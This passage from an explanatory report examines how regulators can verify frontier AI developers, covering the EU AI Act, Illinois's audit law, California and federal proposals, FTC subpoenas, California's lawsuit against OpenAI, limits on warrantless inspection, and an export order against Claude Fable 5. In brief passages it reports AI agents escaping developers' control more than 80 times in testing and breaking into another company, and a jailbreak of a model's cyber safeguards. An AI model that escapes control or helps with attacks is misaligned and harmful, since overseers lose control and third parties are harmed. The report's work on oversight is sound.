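Most leading developers are American or Chinese, and the Commission can't send inspectors to their offices in those countries. The Act partly makes up for this by applying to every company that puts a general-purpose model on the EU market. Non-EU developers of models with systemic risk must appoint a representative in the EU, and the maximum fine depends on worldwide turnover. A developer with many European customers would have a lot to lose by refusing the Commission's demands.

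A company with no offices or assets in the EU could more easily ignore a fine. Restricting its model might achieve little if people had already downloaded the weights. A developer can avoid most of the Commission's demands by not offering a model in Europe, as Meta did with some Llama models in 2024, complaining of unpredictable regulation. European users would then go without the model, and the Commission would lose its main legal basis for examining it.

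The developer's own government could also obstruct access, as the United States did when it asked developers to withhold new models from UK AISI. If Washington asked a developer to withhold a model already on sale in Europe from the Commission, the developer might have to choose between paying a European fine and defying its own government.

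## What American law can require

No American law expressly gives a regulator the right to evaluate an AI model, as European law does for the European Commission. Illinois will soon require large developers to hire an auditor, and investigators can compel a company they suspect of breaking the law to produce evidence. Several developers have promised the White House they will accept outside auditors, but there is no set penalty for breaking that promise.

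### The Illinois audit

Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, a 2026 law better known as SB 315, requires large developers to commission an independent audit every year. The law covers companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and that, with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. The duty begins on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a company first qualifies, whichever is later.

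The audit covers the developer's compliance with the law's main requirements. Each developer must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks, which Illinois defines much as California does. The framework must explain how the developer tests for dangerous abilities, protects unreleased weights and manages the risks of using its models internally. But the developer decides how strict the framework is, so a developer that promises only an easy test for biological risks complies by running that test.

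The law is more useful for checking claims about internal use. It defines a frontier model by the computing power used in training, so a model counts even if the company never releases it. The developer must send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. The auditor checks compliance with this duty too, which gives it a clearer legal basis than the European Commission has for asking about unreleased models. The auditor could still miss a model that the developer left off every list.

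The auditor is entitled to "all materials reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of everything the developer has published under the law. The developer can make the auditor read them on its own premises, forbid copying and restrict note-taking, but these limits do not entitle it to withhold evidence. The law does not mention interviews with staff or tests of the models. An auditor might argue that a model is one of the necessary materials, but a developer could dispute that.

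### Who chooses the auditor and who reads the report

The developer chooses and pays the auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), a law firm's summary, notes that the auditor must have demonstrated competence, including technical expertise in AI safety. These rules would exclude the most obvious conflicts of interest, but not the auditor's interest in being rehired next year. The arrangement also does not meet AAL-3's requirement for outside funding.

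Facebook's privacy audits are a discouraging precedent. Under a 2012 settlement with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, Facebook had to commission an outside assessment every two years. It hired the accounting firm PwC, which reported in 2017 that Facebook's privacy controls were working effectively. The assessment covered the period when Facebook learned that Cambridge Analytica, a political consulting firm, had obtained data on millions of its users. A new settlement in 2019 required Facebook to pay $5 billion, gave the FTC the power to approve or remove the assessor, and required the assessor to do its own sampling and testing instead of relying mainly on management's word. Illinois officials have no power to approve or remove an AI developer's auditor.

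The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it. It can redact material to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as it can without revealing the protected information. The report must also describe the audit's methods and what kind of information the auditor reviewed, so readers should be able to tell whether the auditor examined training logs or only read policies.

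The state attorney general and the Illinois emergency management agency also receive the redacted version. The law gives them no express right to the full text, but it exempts any unredacted copy they hold from public records requests. The legislature evidently expected they might obtain one.

Under the Illinois law, a developer that fails to have the audit done can face a civil penalty of up to $1 million, and up to $3 million for each later violation. Only the attorney general can sue for the penalty. For the smallest company the law covers, $1 million is about 0.2 per cent of annual revenue. The European Commission could fine a company of that size €15 million for refusing access to a model.

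The list of violations doesn't specifically include withholding material from the auditor. The attorney general could argue that an audit without the necessary material does not meet the law's requirements, but would have to persuade a court. The auditor could at least record a refusal in its report.

### California and New York

Neither California nor New York requires an independent audit, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). California has instead begun to regulate the people who would carry one out.

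| Law | When it applies | What it does about outside checks |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Audits from January 2028 | Requires a yearly audit of large developers |
| California SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act | In force since January 2026 | Requires large developers to describe their approach to outside assessments, but requires no audit |
| California SB 813 | State agency must act by January 2028 | Creates officially designated verification organisations, which developers may use |
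| California AB 1405 | Registry by January 2029 | Requires auditors to register before they conduct certain AI audits |
| New York RAISE Act | From January 2027 | Requires published safety plans and incident reports, but no audit |

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed SB 813 and AB 1405 on 9 September 2026. Under SB 813, a state agency will designate private bodies with proven expertise in assessing AI risks (CalMatters, *SB 813*, 2026). The law's author, state senator Jerry McNerney, describes it as voluntary. An early draft would have given developers some protection in injury lawsuits if one of these bodies had certified their model. The legislature dropped that provision, which removed one of the main reasons for a developer to volunteer.

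Under AB 1405, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), a registered auditor may not negotiate for a job with a company while auditing it, or conduct an audit if a business relationship would reasonably be expected to impair its independence. Accenture's partnership with Anthropic might raise a problem under the independence rule if Faculty's evaluation legally counted as an audit. The state can investigate complaints and remove an auditor from the registry.

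The two laws may make it easier to find a competent auditor and harder to pass off a friendly consultant as one, but neither requires an unwilling company to let an auditor in.

### Federal proposals

In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft bill with a much stronger audit duty. It would require developers with annual revenue above $500 million to have an audit every six months. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) reports that auditors would have full access to a company's records, personnel and systems. That access would settle the questions about staff and models that the Illinois law leaves open.

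The draft also has a more serious penalty of up to $1 million per violation per day. A developer that kept an auditor out for a month could owe about $30 million, and the amount would keep growing until it let the auditor in. CAISI, which now tests models only by agreement, would certify the auditors, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026).

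In return, states would lose the power for three years to regulate how companies develop AI models. Tech Times reports that the bill would "federalize" the frontier safety laws of Illinois, California and New York, which critics saw as little different from abolishing them. Labour unions and consumer groups opposed the bill within hours. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that a safety group complained the bill did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

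Judged only as verification, federal audits on these terms would be better than the Illinois ones, but the audit requirement would expire after three years unless Congress renewed it. The Illinois law is more cautious, and lets a developer comply by following a federal standard only if that standard requires audits at least roughly as strict as the state's own.

This was at least the third attempt in Congress to override state AI laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on such laws from a budget bill, and a later attempt to use the annual defence bill also failed. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to withhold some broadband funding from states whose AI laws it considered onerous. The executive order puts pressure on the states but can't repeal their laws.

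Another House bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), followed in July 2026. In *The FRONTIER Act Explained*, Restrepo (2026) wrote that it could become the country's first comprehensive framework for overseeing frontier AI. Until Congress passes such a bill, a developer not covered by the Illinois law has no legal duty to give an auditor access.

### The FTC's demands

Investigators already have ways to get evidence from a company that hasn't agreed to an audit. On 30 September 2026, an FTC official confirmed that the agency was investigating AI companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, for possible unfair or deceptive practices, according to ABC News' *FTC opens probe into safety of AI, including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026). Two weeks later, the FTC sent both companies civil investigative demands, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*.

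The FTC can issue a civil investigative demand, a type of subpoena, without going to court. With one, it can order a company to hand over documents, answer written questions and send people to testify under oath. The October demands sought records of safety incidents and safeguards, along with marketing material and information on privacy policies, according to Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures*. The FTC reportedly also planned to question senior executives and send demands to other organisations.

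If the FTC requests marketing material and incident records together, it can compare what a company told its customers with what the company knew. Suppose a developer advertised that it closely monitored all its agents, while its employees warned in an internal report that the monitoring had stopped working. An evaluator who only tested the model could not find that report. But a demand for documents doesn't entitle the FTC to search the company's offices, and it is unclear whether such a demand would let the agency run its own tests on an unreleased model.

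The company can object that a demand is too broad or falls outside the FTC's authority. If the company refuses, the FTC has to ask a federal court to enforce the demand, and the company risks punishment for contempt only if it disobeys the court's order. Courts usually enforce a demand that is reasonably specific and relevant to a lawful investigation. A determined company could still delay for months, whereas the European Commission can fine a company for refusing without going to court first.

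The FTC can also order companies to provide information for a general study, even if it doesn't suspect them of anything. In January 2024 it sent such orders to Alphabet, Amazon, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI about their investments and partnerships. The companies had 45 days to respond, and FTC staff published a report almost a year after sending the orders. A similar study of safety practices could cover the whole industry, but companies release new models every few months and could release several before the report came out.

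The public normally sees little of what the FTC collects unless the agency brings a case or publishes a report. By early December the FTC had apparently released no findings from its 2026 investigation. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, belongs to the White House's AI task force, which Engadget describes as more concerned with American industry's lead than with regulation. An investigation that depends on political appointees may not last as long as a duty written into law, though Ferguson's place on the task force doesn't show that he will protect the companies.

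### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena in October 2026 and sued the company on 16 November. He alleges that it tested dangerous models in "a flawed and exploitable testing environment" (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*, 2026). He claims that OpenAI broke the state's law against unfair and fraudulent business practices, partly by making misleading statements about safety, and that its testing is a public nuisance, meaning that it harms or endangers many people.

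The case has already produced a figure that METR and Redwood could not have obtained by investigating a single attack. According to the complaint, OpenAI told the attorney general that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) points out that the company reported these cases itself and that they are not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. Outsiders still have to rely on OpenAI's count, but a company takes a much greater legal risk by misleading an official investigation than by leaving an incident out of a blog post.

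OpenAI replied that the suit seemed to single it out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). OpenAI also pointed to the technical and independent reports it had published. California argues in its complaint that nobody knows the full extent of the violations because OpenAI hasn't been transparent. No court has yet decided who is right.

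If the case goes ahead, California can use discovery, the stage of a lawsuit in which each side must give the other relevant evidence. It can demand documents and question OpenAI's employees under oath. Unlike an FTC demand, discovery can also include inspecting and testing the other side's property, so the state could ask to run one of the models involved in the attack. OpenAI would probably object that this was dangerous or would expose its secrets. A judge could refuse the test, allow it under supervision, or limit who saw the results.

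Discovery can also reach other organisations. The state could seek records from Hugging Face or a cloud provider, or ask for the private version of METR and Redwood's report. This might reveal a great deal, but a developer that expects a court to obtain an evaluator's notes may share less information with the next evaluator. Confidential legal advice is generally exempt from discovery, which gives companies a reason to involve their lawyers in internal investigations.

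| | FTC demand | State investigative subpoena | Discovery in California's courts |
|---|---|---|---|
| When it is available | During an FTC investigation or study | During an investigation by the attorney general | After someone has filed a lawsuit |
| What it can reach | Documents, written answers, testimony | Documents, written answers, testimony | All of these, plus inspection and testing of property |
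| Likely time | Weeks for a first answer, months if the company objects | Much the same | Usually 30 days to answer a request, often years until the case ends |
| Who settles a dispute | A federal court | A state court | The judge in the case |
| What the public sees | Usually nothing before a case or report | Usually nothing before a lawsuit | Evidence used in court, unless the judge seals it |

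Most evidence from discovery stays private unless one side files it with the court or uses it at trial. If California and OpenAI settle early, the public may never see that evidence. But the settlement could require regular outside assessments, as Facebook's did. A company facing a lawsuit must generally preserve relevant evidence, including logs.

The state wants a court to order changes at OpenAI, take away any profits from the alleged misconduct and impose penalties of $2,500 per violation on each defendant. If the court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations by each of the two named defendants, the penalties would total $400,000. They could be far larger if the court counted every customer who read a misleading statement. An order to change OpenAI's practices would probably matter more than a $400,000 penalty.

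The weakness of all these methods is that investigators usually begin after something has gone wrong. The FTC and California acted after OpenAI's agents had broken into another company. An attorney general who merely wondered whether a laboratory was using a stronger model internally might struggle to justify a broad demand, although an employee's report could justify one.

### Could inspectors arrive unannounced?

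The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution protects businesses as well as homes from unreasonable searches. Three Supreme Court cases largely determine what would happen if a government inspector arrived unannounced at an AI laboratory.

In 1975 a federal workplace-safety inspector asked to inspect the working areas of an electrical and plumbing business in Idaho. Its owner, Bill Barlow, refused because the inspector had no warrant. In *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978), the Supreme Court sided with Barlow, even though Congress had authorised inspections without warrants. But the Court made these warrants fairly easy to get. An agency doesn't need evidence that the business has broken the law if it can show a judge that it chose the business under a neutral plan. The judge can also issue the warrant without telling the business.

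The main exception is for closely regulated industries. In *New York v. Burger* (1987), police had searched a Brooklyn junkyard without a warrant and found stolen vehicles and parts. The court upheld the search because junkyard owners had long operated under detailed regulation, and set three conditions for such inspections:

- The government must have a substantial interest in regulating the industry.
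- Inspections without warrants must be necessary to make the regulation work.
- The law must give owners clear notice that inspections can happen, and limit their time, place and scope.

*Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015) concerned a city rule requiring hotels to show their guest registers to the police on demand. A hotelkeeper who refused could be arrested on the spot. The court struck the rule down because hotelkeepers could not have a neutral decision-maker review the demand before they faced punishment. It also refused to treat hotels as closely regulated, and noted that it had recognised only four such industries: alcohol sales, firearms dealing, mining and junkyards.

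Suppose California passed a law allowing inspectors to enter any large AI laboratory without notice and search for undisclosed models. Under *Barlow's*, a company could probably refuse entry to an inspector who had no warrant, and the state could not punish it for refusing.

The state would reply that AI is now closely regulated, but it would probably lose. California's safety law has applied only since January 2026, and it mostly requires developers to publish plans and report incidents. Many ordinary businesses are more heavily regulated. The state's best comparison would be mining, where the danger of the work was an important reason for allowing warrantless inspections. The Hugging Face attack would help that argument. A licensing system with detailed safety rules would help more, but even then the law would have to limit what inspectors could search.

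A better approach would be to get a warrant first. To get one, the state could choose laboratories at random from a list of all large developers, or show a judge a credible report from an employee. With a warrant, inspectors could arrive unannounced, and a company that turned them away would be defying a court. The warrant might allow them to enter particular rooms and copy records of what a particular group of computers was running. It probably wouldn't let them read every employee's messages. Employees could decline to answer questions unless subpoenaed.

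If the inspectors instead asked for the logs without a warrant, *Patel* would require that the company have a chance to object before it faced a penalty. Somebody could delete the logs during that delay. The court suggested in *Patel* that police who suspected tampering could guard a hotel's register until the hearing. The equivalent for an AI laboratory might be a sealed copy that nobody could open until a judge had ruled. Making the copy would be harder if the logs were on servers in several states.

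A state's inspectors also can't use their powers in another state, so Illinois could not send officials to search an office in San Francisco. That is a practical reason to make the developer hire an auditor instead. The Illinois approach probably raises fewer Fourth Amendment problems too, because the company chooses the auditor it lets in and can defend itself in court before it pays any penalty.

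The government has more freedom when it is a customer. It could refuse to buy a developer's models unless the contract allowed later inspections, and by signing, the developer would give standing consent to them. A developer that sells a lot to the military or other agencies might accept, but one with mainly private customers could easily decline.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Its commitments cover internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The companies thus accepted in principle something Illinois requires by law.

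The accord has no legal force. ABC News reports that Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, called the commitments voluntary, while Trump said the agreement was "morally" binding. If a company never appoints an auditor, or appoints one and shows it very little, the accord imposes no fine and gives the auditor no right it can enforce in court.

OpenAI linked its November agreements with evaluators to the accord but kept the right to refuse some of the evaluators' requests. An auditor working under the Illinois law would at least have a legal right to the material it reasonably needed.

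A voluntary promise can still have legal consequences if a company uses it to reassure customers. The FTC has long treated broken privacy promises as deceptive, and it could treat a broken safety promise the same way. If a developer advertised that an independent auditor had examined its controls when none had, the FTC or a state attorney general would have a fairly straightforward case. A vague promise to take safety seriously would be much harder to enforce. California's suit alleges that OpenAI's public assurances about safety were deceptive, so it should help show which assurances courts will treat as deceptive.

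The accord may therefore make developers more careful about what they say. It could also encourage them to say less, because a company that never describes its audits can't mislead anyone about them. The Illinois law avoids this problem by requiring developers to publish the auditor's report.

### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

The federal government does not always need to audit a model to stop a company from offering it. On 12 June 2026 Anthropic switched off two of its models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for all customers because of a government demand. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the company received an export control directive at 5:21 that afternoon. The directive barred all foreign nationals from using either model, including those who lived in the United States or worked for Anthropic.

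A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the letter, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). Anthropic said it had to disable the models for everyone to be sure of complying, although the government had not ordered it to cut off American customers. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) calls the order the first known use of export controls on a particular frontier model.

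The dispute was about whether Fable's safeguards worked. Anthropic understood that the government had learned of a jailbreak that could help with cyberattacks. The company said the demonstration it reviewed revealed only a few minor, previously known flaws, which other public models could also find. It also said the letter gave no details of the security concern and the government had offered only verbal evidence. Anthropic had a strong commercial interest in playing the problem down, and the government may have had intelligence it could not share. Customers had no independent report to help them judge either account.

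Anthropic complied but objected, saying the government should block a model only through a fair and transparent process set out in law and based on technical facts. This is reasonable, although an emergency order may sometimes have to come before a full evaluation. The government could have reduced the uncertainty by having an independent team repeat the jailbreak soon afterwards and publish the result without the dangerous details.

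The order also made outside testing harder. UK AISI had helped test Fable's safeguards before release, and a ban on access by any foreign national would on its face have covered its British staff. Some of the people best placed to check whether the jailbreak was serious would then have needed the US government's permission to try it.
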